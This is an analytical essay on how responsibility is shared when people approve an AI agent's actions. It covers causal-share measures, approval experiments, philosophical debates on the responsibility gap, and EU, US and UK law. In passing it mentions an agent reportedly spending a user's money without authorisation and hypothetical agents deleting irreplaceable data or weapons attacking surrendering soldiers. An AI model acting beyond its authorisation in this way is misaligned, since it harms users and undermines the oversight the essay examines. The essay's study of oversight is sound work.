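H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97% of the time has an entropy of only 0.19 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads will rarely be wrong. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows Y. Douer and Meyer define the person's share of causal responsibility as

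share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the action the system finally carries out. Y covers everything on the machine's side, including the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. Any uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known must come from the person.

Suppose an agent examines many folders and proposes deleting half of them. It deletes only what the approver allows, which is 97% of the proposed deletions, so it deletes 48.5% of all the folders. The total uncertainty about what happens to a folder is then 0.999 bits. Someone who knows what the agent proposed has no uncertainty about the folders it did not propose deleting, and 0.194 bits about each of the others. The average is 0.097 bits, which is about 10% of the total, and this is the approver's share.

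The table repeats the calculation for other approvers, assuming that one proposal in 1,000 is wrong.

| Approver | Proposals approved | Catch rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses every wrong proposal and nothing else | 99.9% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Refuses 3% of proposals, including most of the wrong ones | 97% | 90% | 10% |
| Refuses 3% of proposals at random | 97% | 3% | 10% |
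| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 62% |

The formula depends on how often people depart from the machine's proposals, not on whether they are right to. When wrong proposals are rare, a perfect approver therefore has a much smaller share of responsibility than someone who decides by tossing a coin. A small share then doesn't show that the approver is useless, and a large one may mean that they are refusing far too many proposals.

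An approver who could have refused but never did has a share of zero, the same as someone whose prompt offers no way to refuse. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) mentions a hypothetical weapon operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on. Zero seems a fair description of that operator's influence, but it also applies to an approver who could have opened the folder and never bothered.

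Another measure gives the opposite result. It assigns each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's own choice decisive. A refusal alone would have saved the folder, so N is 0 and the approver who said yes has a responsibility of 1. If two approvers had both said yes and either yes was enough, N would be 1 and each would have a responsibility of one half. Douer and Meyer object that this measure requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, so a designer can't use it to predict an operator's average contribution. That is a good reason to want an average as well, but a responsibility of zero still poorly describes a mistake the approver could have prevented with one click.

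The share also depends on what counts as a machine variable. Claude Code's approval figures cover only occasions when the agent proposed something. If Y records only that fact, it never varies, and the person's share is 100% even though they approve 97% of proposals. If Y includes the full text of each command, an excellent approver's share can be zero. For example, someone who refuses a command exactly when it contains a dangerous instruction is completely predictable from the text, however much harm they prevent. This result is partly reasonable, because a filter with the same rule could replace them. But it also means that approvers get a share only if they use information the machine doesn't have or decide erratically.

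### A weapon operator with a final say

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as "noise", meaning something that resembles a target. A person decides whether to fire, and can order fire even on an object classified as noise. The person and the machine observe different features, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The model assumes that the person is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is, so the person never refuses at random.

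The person's share of responsibility depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each distinguish targets from noise. This ability is usually measured by detection sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average noise. In the paper's example, where a fifth of the objects are targets, the person's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero beyond three times. If the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is 60–80% when both are poor and 40–60% when both are good, because a poor machine gives the person little information.

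These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, a rational operator should rely less on the machine. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of responsibility is under 10% if their decision thresholds are similar, but rises to 40–50% if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. The owner of irreplaceable photographs should likewise refuse more deletions if the agent gives little weight to such losses, even if the agent is far better than the owner at recognising copies.

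The model leaves out time, so the operator's share of responsibility is the same whether the weapon waits for permission or fires unless someone stops it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between these arrangements is sometimes smaller than people think, but this holds only if the operator responds in time.

### Predicted, measured and felt shares

To test the model, Douer and Meyer had students inspect products from an imaginary factory. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and a red or green light from a classification system, then accepted or rejected the product. Defective products had longer rectangles on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of good products. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and lost two for accepting a defective one.

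In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. Half the students judged rectangles so difficult that their own detection sensitivity matched the worse system's, while the other half judged easier ones and matched the better system's sensitivity. The second experiment gave 30 students the hard rectangles and compared the better system with an equally sensitive one that caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of good products. After using each system, students answered questions about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

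| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | High | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | High sensitivity, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, but it is based on only six group averages, and a high correlation can occur despite large errors. In both experiments, when less accurate students used the better system, their share was more than three times the predicted 12%. On the model's assumptions, a rational student would have overruled the system in about 1.5% of trials, while the students' average decision thresholds imply about 10%.

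The extra influence made their decisions worse. These students overestimated their own ability and would have done better by following the light every time. A rule requiring approvers to have a substantial causal share could therefore worsen decisions if they met it by refusing more often. Douer and Meyer warn that people who sense they have little effect on the outcome may interfere too much or lose the motivation to act when they should.

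Students judged their own contributions fairly well, at least in relative terms. The correlation between felt contribution and measured share was 0.94 across the same six averages. But felt contribution depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the student had actually contributed. A polished agent might therefore make its approvers feel less involved even if its proposals are poor.

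The questions about contribution concerned reliance on the system, which differs from feeling answerable for the result. A separate question covered whether a person using the system "remains responsible" for the process. In the first experiment, less accurate students with the better system rated their own contribution at 2.5 on average but averaged 4.3 on this question. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings and found the same pattern in both, but rescaling hides a difference in level. Because the questions are worded differently, the gap only weakly suggests that people think someone can remain responsible for a process they add little to.

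Approvers may be worse than these students at judging their own influence. The students saw after every trial whether they were right, and 40% of the products were defective. Someone who approves a deletion may not discover the mistake for months. A share is also harder to calculate at work, because the formula assumes stable behaviour. An average over a long day would combine an alert morning with a tired evening, so Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), another demonstration of the model, adds that some jobs have too few workers for a systematic survey.

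### One decision in the past

The share is an average over many decisions, so it can't measure how much one approver contributed to the loss of one folder. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for single decisions in which the person has the final say.

One measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the belief that the machine's output alone would justify, the belief that the person's own observations alone would justify, and the belief that combines both correctly. The nearer the combined belief is to the person's own, the larger their share of the information. The other measure scores how reasonable the choice was:

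reasonableness = e^(expected utility of the choice made) ÷ e^(expected utility of the best choice)

In the paper's example, a machine reports a danger. Its output alone would justify a 72% belief that the danger is real, while the person's own observation alone would justify only 1%. Correctly combining the two gives 8%, so the person supplied 79% of the information. The person ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. Their choice still scores 1 for reasonableness despite the bad outcome, because ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it had an expected value of −8.4.

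In the folder case, suppose the approver knows only the payoffs and the agent's 95% estimate. The combined belief is then the same as the agent's, so the approver's share of the information is zero. Approving the deletion has an expected value of −4.05, compared with 0 for refusing, and scores 0.02 for reasonableness. But if the prompt described the folder as a spare copy without mentioning any doubt, and the approver had good reason to believe it, approving would score 1.

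The reasonableness score also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Measuring every gain and loss in units ten times as large changes −4.05 to −0.405 and raises the score from 0.02 to 0.67 for the same decision. The recommendations of expected-utility theory, by contrast, don't depend on the unit.

Both measures take the person's knowledge as given. The safety driver in Tempe was looking down and had seen nothing that called for braking, so the measures might score her inaction as reasonable. They leave out what she would have seen if she had been watching the road. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) account for how much each party can be expected to know. They describe the human and the AI with equations that show how each variable depends on the others, and use these to work out what would have happened otherwise. They argue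 that existing methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most to the outcome.

This kind of analysis could separate careless approvers from those who had no way to check. But someone still has to judge what the approver's duties required them to know, which can't be determined from a record of the decision.

### Drone overseers with one option or six

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) measured how responsible people feel when a machine limits their choices. The analysis covered 274 of the 280 people recruited online. Each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions selectable,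 or only four, two or one.

In the first nine flights, participants could always select the right action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with one selectable action faced much the same choice as an approver, since they could only accept or refuse the machine's proposal. They felt less responsible than each of the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from one another. They also decided faster and more accurately. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with two actions and people with six.

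The study's design largely explains this gain in accuracy. The single proposed action was correct in each of the first nine flights, so participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. The study shows that people usually accept good proposals, but it doesn't measure how often they would catch bad ones.

No available action could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, so no group had more influence over it than another. Yet participants with two or more options reported feeling more responsible than those with one. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but on this flight none of the choices could change the outcome. Participants may not have realised this, and the earlier flights had given them reason to think their choices mattered. The result still suggests that a designer could make people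 feel responsible by offering options that achieve nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

The paper is inconsistent on two other points. Its abstract states that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options, without stating its direction. Ratings of the developer didn't differ significantly. The paper also lists 50 decisions in which participants rejected every action, but later gives the number as 44 out of 2,800. The 2,800 total fits the 280 people recruited rather than the 274 analysed. On either count, participants rejected every action less than 2% of the time.

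### How onlookers divide the blame

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied how people assign blame for a crash that kills a pedestrian. In each case, a primary and a secondary driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

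Wrong approvals usually fit this second pattern, because the agent proposed the wrong action and the approver failed to stop it. If the agent had deleted the folder without asking, only the agent would have made a mistake at that point. Adding a confirmation prompt could therefore shift blame from the agent to the approver even if it prevented no losses, which would help explain Elish's moral crumple zone. However, this conclusion is extrapolated from fatal car crashes, and onlookers might be more forgiving if they knew that an approver had seen only the words "spare copy".

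Awad and colleagues worry that juries with this tendency would put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggest that legislators may need to set safety rules directly. The Tesla verdict, in which jurors assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, is consistent with this concern. But one verdict can't establish a bias, and those jurors had detailed evidence of the driver's negligence.

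People who have supervised a machine themselves may be more willing to blame it. The drone overseers who had a choice spread responsibility across themselves, the AI and its developer, but they had just crashed a drone, which also gave them a reason to spread the blame. Participants in every group held the AI and the developer equally responsible.

An approver who refuses 3% of proposals at random and approves a wrong deletion could therefore have a causal share of 10%, feel less responsible than someone with more options, and get most of the blame. These results are compatible because they measure different things. The 10% share describes variation across all the agent's proposals, nearly all of which were harmless, so it doesn't mean that the approver caused 10% of the loss. Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could help courts by showing when a person had very little influence.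 That seems a reasonable use, but the share is a poor basis for dividing damages.

The catch rate measures an approver's influence on harm more directly. If the approver refuses 14% of the wrong deletions an agent would otherwise have carried out, the other 86% happen whether or not the agent asks.

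## Moral arguments about who should answer

An approver who prevents few losses may still deserve blame for the ones they let through. The Tempe driver could not have prevented anything while she was watching television, but she chose to watch it. Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between suitable alternatives based on those facts.

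### Who knew about the doubt

Approvers usually have some control, since they can refuse. The knowledge condition is harder to meet when an agent acts on uncertain information, because it may be that nobody knows the decisive fact. In the folder example, the agent has an estimate of 95%, while the approver has the word "spare" to go on. The principal, if different from the approver, may know only that an agent is tidying a disk.

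A person can be responsible for deleting a folder without knowing whether it was a spare copy. Someone who deletes a colleague's folder knowing there is a 5% chance that it is the only copy can't plead ignorance if it turns out to be. Knowing about the risk is enough to make them responsible for taking it. If responsibility required knowing whether the folder was a spare, no one who was unsure could be responsible for deleting it, which would excuse far too much.

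Blame therefore depends on who knew about the doubt. The agent's estimate includes it, but few people think it is appropriate to blame today's agents. It can be appropriate to blame the approver, but the prompt doesn't mention the doubt. The principal may know that agents make mistakes without knowing about this one. Even so, ignorance is a poor excuse for an approver who could have opened the folder or a principal who never asked how the agent recognises a spare copy.

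### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from an ordinary practice. We hold the operator responsible for harm from a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer responsible for harm from one that doesn't. If someone burns their house down with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias argues that this practice breaks down when machines learn:

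1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour if they don't have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. For a growing number of harms, therefore, there is nobody we can justly hold responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He thinks society can't do without such machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap in responsibility. He doesn't think an expert could confirm each decision, because people often use these machines where no expert is available. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, for instance, would be unnecessary if every area had an experienced pathologist.

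Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths in it, and that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because nobody could. He imagines such a weapon deliberately bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, and they couldn't control what the weapon learned. The commander didn't choose the target. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer.

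He accepts that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat becomes too fast for people. He also argues that a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire by looking at icons a computer has generated from radar data. The Patriot crew in 2003 were in much the same position.

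Matthias's second premise is too weak to support his conclusion. A company can't predict which folder its agent will wrongly delete, but it can predict that an agent with permission to delete will eventually delete something it shouldn't. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out an error in a particular case. But we often blame people for creating a risk without expecting them to foresee the victim, as we do with a driver who ignores worn brakes. Matthias also allows that a lift maker who failed to warn customers of the dangers might be responsible for selling the lift. Similar reasoning applies to many decisions about software agents, such as what they may access and whether to keep backups.

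Sparrow's argument relies on a strong sense of autonomy, in which a machine forms and revises its own desires, beliefs and values. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, he thinks its commander may be responsible for it, as for artillery shells that land off target. It is debatable whether any current agent has more autonomy than such a weapon. Even if one did, his comparison with parents whose children have left home would fit badly, because a deployer can restrict the agent's access or switch it off. The deployer would still be responsible for granting that access, just as an employer is responsible for giving a new temp the only key to an archive, even though the temp acts freely.

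These objections narrow the gap in responsibility but do not close it, because an agent may destroy the only copy of some data even when the maker, the deployer and the approver have all taken reasonable care.

### Whether every gap needs filling

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't fit to be held responsible either, then there is nobody to hold responsible and it is a mistake to demand that someone answer for the harm. Danaher also describes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's reply that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct without controlling each action, as they can for human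 subordinates.

The first half of Tigard's dilemma is convincing when someone gave the agent too much access or ignored a warning. The second half is less convincing because it treats a deletion that nobody is to blame for like a lightning strike that destroys a disk. People's decisions don't affect whether lightning strikes, but a company that profits from an agent could have arranged for someone to check its work. If it didn't, the people who lost their files can complain about that choice, even if nobody was at fault when the files were deleted.

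Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral demands conflict and every option leaves something wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces one. People cope by telling themselves that the choice isn't really tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Danaher argues that handing it to a machine can remove some of the psychological and moral burden, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. He doesn't claim this for every gap, and he notes that some machines make the burden heavier.

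This argument doesn't apply to the folder. The doctor's choice stays tragic however much she learns, but the doubt about the folder disappears as soon as someone finds the second copy. If nobody had to answer for the deletion, people would have less reason to look for that copy. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide which patients the machine will prioritise, and that person faces a similar tragic choice. A confirmation prompt would also undo much of the benefit, because a doctor who has to click "yes" bears the burden again.

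### What makes control meaningful

Other philosophers have tried to specify what people need to stay responsible for a machine. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" (summarised in Baum, Kiener and colleagues, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

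Suppose an approver sees only the question "Delete the spare copy of Photos to free 40 GB?" One of their reasons is that they don't want to lose an only copy. If the agent had mistaken the only copy for a spare, the prompt would look the same and the approver would give the same answer, so their approval doesn't track that reason. It can track other reasons, since an approver who wanted to keep two copies could say no. The agent's deletions may still depend on whether a second copy exists, but only because of the agent's own check, to which the approval adds nothing.

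The approver also can't satisfy the tracing condition if they don't know how the agent recognises a spare copy. The system could still satisfy it, because it requires only one suitable person, such as an engineer who tested the check. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even though the person who confirms its actions has very little control. If a company wants its approvers to be the responsible people, it has to tell them where the second copy is and how the agent compared the two, and let them open both, rather than give them only a summary.

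Tracking also has to cover more than immediate reasons. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci point out that a self-driving car can brake and merge correctly but still fail to respond to the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. They call such broad plans and values distal reasons, and call immediate ones, such as a reason to slow down now, proximal reasons.

### Rules set before the agent acts

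Baum and colleagues argue that confirming individual actions is a poor way to make an agent respect distal reasons. Their example is a "secretary agent" that handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour for the leader of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the leader cares a great deal about supervising them. Confirming every refusal would use up the time the agent was supposed to save, and the leader might approve them all without noticing the pattern.

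They propose that she should oversee the agent mainly by setting rules before it starts. The rules would cover:

- the agent's purposes, and which comes first when they conflict
- what it may and may not do, such as whether it can forward unpublished manuscripts
- what it should consider when no rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to her students
- when it must stop and ask, for example because it is very uncertain, the stakes are high, or its decisions are drifting away from what she wants

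She would then inspect the results regularly and revise the rules. The agent would still ask for confirmation, but only under the conditions she has set.

This should work better for the secretary agent than confirming every action, since no single prompt would reveal the pattern. But good rules are hard to write in advance. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules beforehand blocked fewer excessive actions than people who judged each action separately. The experiment tested only part of the proposal, because participants couldn't inspect the results and revise their rules. Still, it suggests that a first set of rules may be worse than case-by-case approval, which matters if the first mistake is irreversible.

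The rules also shouldn't rely on the agent's confidence alone. For the folder, a safer rule would require the agent to ask before permanently deleting photographs unless it has compared both copies byte by byte.

Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that written rules and inspection records could create an illusion of control. They reply that their framework makes the illusion easier to detect, because the rules have to state reasons and the inspections have to look for patterns across many actions. They admit that the framework doesn't prevent the illusion. Someone also has to look for it, and the people affected may be badly placed to do so. The people who set rules in Yan's experiment, for example, still felt in control.

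The proposal also requires that the leader have time to inspect the agent's work and that the software apply her revisions promptly and reliably. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet the technical requirements. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, organisations that cannot yet provide it should wait to deploy them.

### Answering without being at fault

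Suppose the group leader writes careful rules and inspects the results, but the agent leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues say she is strictly answerable, meaning she owes the people affected an explanation even though she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. But she is open to blame only if she can neither justify her rules nor show that she couldn't reasonably have known about a flaw in them.

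In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver would disrespect the parents by telling them that the death was bad luck and nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, the driver owes them an account, even if he can say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

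David Shoemaker, another philosopher, objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had no such opportunity in the moment. Kiener replies that the driver had one earlier, when he could take precautions such as checking his brakes. The group leader had the same kind of opportunity each time she revised the agent's rules.

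The lorry example shows that the driver owes the parents something, but it is less clear that this is a form of responsibility rather than ordinary decency towards people he has hurt. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a proof. Even if he is right, it fills only part of the gap. Matthias was also concerned with blame and liability, and an explanation from someone who did nothing wrong doesn't provide either.

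Luck is a further problem, because two leaders might write equally careful rules and only one might meet a case that her rules don't cover. Baum and colleagues reply that both are answerable for what happens within their roles, and that a leader who couldn't have anticipated the case can offer this as an excuse. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. Their reply keeps bad luck from counting as fault in principle, but in practice people will usually demand an explanation only from the unlucky leader, and hindsight may make the missing rule look obvious.

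### What accepting the role commits someone to

An approver's "yes" is one of the causes of the deletion. If Cane is right that the power to refuse brings a duty to check, Kiener's view has the awkward consequence that the approver would be answerable for the loss even if their measured causal share was tiny. Kiener also denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people are involved, so the approver couldn't escape by pointing to the developer. But Baum and colleagues justify strict answerability on the grounds that people had a chance to take precautions, and an approver who had no say in the prompt or the agent's rules may have had little chance to take any.

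The central dispute about confirmation is whether people who accept the approver's role also accept its burden. Matthias describes the traditional version of the view that they do, in which operators signal that they accept responsibility by using a machine as its maker specified. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for what military robots do. The opposing view is that responsibility can't exceed the power and information that come with the role. Sparrow relies on a similar principle when he says it would be unfair to punish a commander for machine choices the commander couldn't control.

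In a hypothetical case, a wedding photographer's studio uses an agent to clear its disks. The developer's manual warns that the agent compares only file names and sizes, so it sometimes mistakes one folder for a copy of another. The studio's manager has read this warning but, to save time, has turned off the setting that shows where the second copy is. An assistant answers 200 of the agent's prompts a day and can't open the folders. He doesn't know about the warning, but he has signed a form accepting responsibility for everything he approves. He approves the deletion of a "spare copy", and a couple lose the only photographs of their wedding.

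| Person | If accepting the role means accepting its burden | If responsibility can't exceed power and information |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant (approver) | Bears most of the blame, because he signed the form and said yes | Bears little, because nothing showed him that this folder was different |
| Manager (deployer) | Can point to his approval, and answers mainly for choosing him | Bears the most, because she knew the weakness and hid what could have exposed the mistake |
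| Developer | Has passed on the risk by describing it in the manual | Bears some, because it could have made the agent compare the files' contents |

The first view has the advantage that the couple know whom to ask. But it would let the manager protect herself by getting someone with less power to sign a form. The assistant's signature means little when he didn't know what risk he was accepting. He also lacks the high standing that Champagne and Tonkens require, so if anyone at the studio could give a blank check, it would be the manager.

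The second view could reward ignorance, since the manager would seem less responsible if she had never read the manual. Its defenders can reply that people are also responsible for what they could reasonably have found out, and for withholding information from others. With that addition, the second view is a fairer basis for blame. Accepting the role still gives the assistant duties he can perform, such as telling the manager that he has no way to check. If he said nothing for months, he deserves some blame for that, but not for failing to recognise this folder.

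On Kiener's view, all three may owe the couple an account. The assistant's account could be short and honest, while the manager's would show that she was at fault.

Now suppose the prompt had shown where both copies were supposed to be, with a button to open them, and the assistant never pressed it. If each check took ten seconds, he would be to blame for the loss under both views. If each took five minutes, he couldn't have checked all 200 folders in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per folder. He would still be to blame under the first view because he signed the form, but under the second, most of the blame would fall on the manager who set his workload.

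## Laws and contracts that divide the loss

The couple who lost their wedding photographs couldn't sue the agent, because nobody can sue, fine or jail a program. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the law therefore has to hold a person or a company responsible. The law firm's candidates are the developer of the model, the vendor that turned it into a product, the business that gave it access, and the employee who set it to work. A confirmation step can affect which of them bears the loss, since some laws require companies to make sure a person can intervene, and others shift the loss once that person has had a chance to do so.

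### A duty to provide an overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as education and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse or disregard its output, and stop it. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, known as automation bias.

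The article requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that, a few days before that date, an amending law postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An agent that clears a photographer's disks probably wouldn't be high-risk even then. Article 14 could prevent a loss like the couple's, but it doesn't provide compensation.

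Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the supplier responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, while the organisation using the system controls many of the causes. In the studio, the developer could improve the prompts, but the manager decides that one assistant will answer 200 of them a day. A separate article of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, though the text doesn't mention it.

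Skitka's flight experiments suggest that a supplier would achieve little by printing a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone wouldn't satisfy the law either, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

However, it would be hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake, because careful people also approve things wrongly. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and the timing of approvals. If a log showed that the assistant had approved 200 prompts in about two seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude that he wasn't checking them, though a single two-second approval would be much weaker evidence.

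Sometimes people don't agree on which answer was right. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the supplier's minimum of 80%, but an overseer might still consider the process fair. If the overseer accepts the list, a court can't simply treat that as a failure to check.

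### Approvals that don't make a decision human

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation prohibits fully automated decisions that use people's personal data, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid the ban by having an employee approve each decision, in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. In their account, a decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on an automated result, even if a person has real power to decide otherwise.

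On this reading, a loan officer who rejects everyone with a low score doesn't turn the rejections into human decisions by clicking "confirm". Laux and Ruschemeier add that this holds even if the supplier and the lender have met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

An officer's high rate of agreement with a score can't settle whether the officer really made the decisions. An officer who checks every applicant's income might reach the same decisions as one who only reads the score. A court would need to know what else each officer considered, but Laux and Ruschemeier say it is almost impossible for outsiders to prove that a person really made a decision.

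### Green's objection to oversight rules

As Green argued in 2022, oversight rules can make a flawed government algorithm look legitimate. Suppose a welfare office buys a system that flags many honest claimants as frauds. The office would struggle to defend acting on the flags automatically, so it has caseworkers confirm each one. They have a few minutes per case and see little except the flag, so they miss most of the errors. When a family loses its benefits, the office can say that a trained person made the decision.

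Article 14 partly answers this objection. It treats human oversight as protection against the risks that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements, so a supplier can't use a caseworker's review to excuse poor testing. It also requires the supplier to make it possible in practice for the caseworker to reject the system's output. The few judges who improved on a risk score needed that freedom to do so.

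Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the article's focus on over-reliance may reflect a choice to accept some wrong refusals to keep decisions in human hands. That seems reasonable when a refusal does little harm, as with the folder. But wrongly overruling a system can also violate someone's rights, as when a caseworker refuses benefits that the system correctly approved.

Green's objection has more force against an exception in the AI Act. Suppliers can decide for themselves that a system for one of the listed uses poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the Act doesn't set standards for the human decision-maker, so a nominal reviewer could help take the system outside Article 14.

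They propose requiring suppliers to check their safeguards against automation bias before using the exception. They also suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators to find it too costly. The cost seems justified for a system that affects whether families receive benefits. Testers could plant errors to see whether the caseworkers' review catches them.

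### Errors that a customer can undo

American contract law gives companies a reason to offer a confirmation step. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Suppose a customer who wants ten photo albums accidentally orders 100 from a shop's automated system. Under Arizona's version of the act, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, the customer can cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also report the mistake promptly, return the albums as the shop reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them.

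The model law's drafters gave a confirmation screen as an example of such an opportunity. Once the shop has shown one, the customer loses this right and has to rely on the contract or the general law of mistake. This is fair for typing errors, because the customer knows best how many albums they want. But the rule doesn't specify how noticeable the screen must be, and a customer who has clicked through dozens of similar screens may miss the error.

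The rule probably wouldn't help a customer whose own agent made the mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions that Operator, an OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation. The model law covers an individual's error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and its drafters treated the actions of a person's own electronic agent as that person's actions. They had in mind a computer that automatically reorders stock, which is much more predictable than an agent built on a language model.

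Another part of the model law assigns the loss according to who could have caught the error. If two parties agree to use an error-detection procedure and only one does, the party that used it can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by using it. The model law also prevents companies from using contracts to remove a customer's right to undo an error. But cancelling the legal effect of a click can't bring back a deleted folder, so this remedy suits purchases much better than deletions.

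### Drivers who must take over

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets rules for when a person becomes responsible for a self-driving car. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in a position to control an authorised self-driving car who isn't controlling it. While the self-driving feature is on, this person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the person must take over, the car issues a "transition demand", and the immunity continues until the time allowed for taking over runs out.

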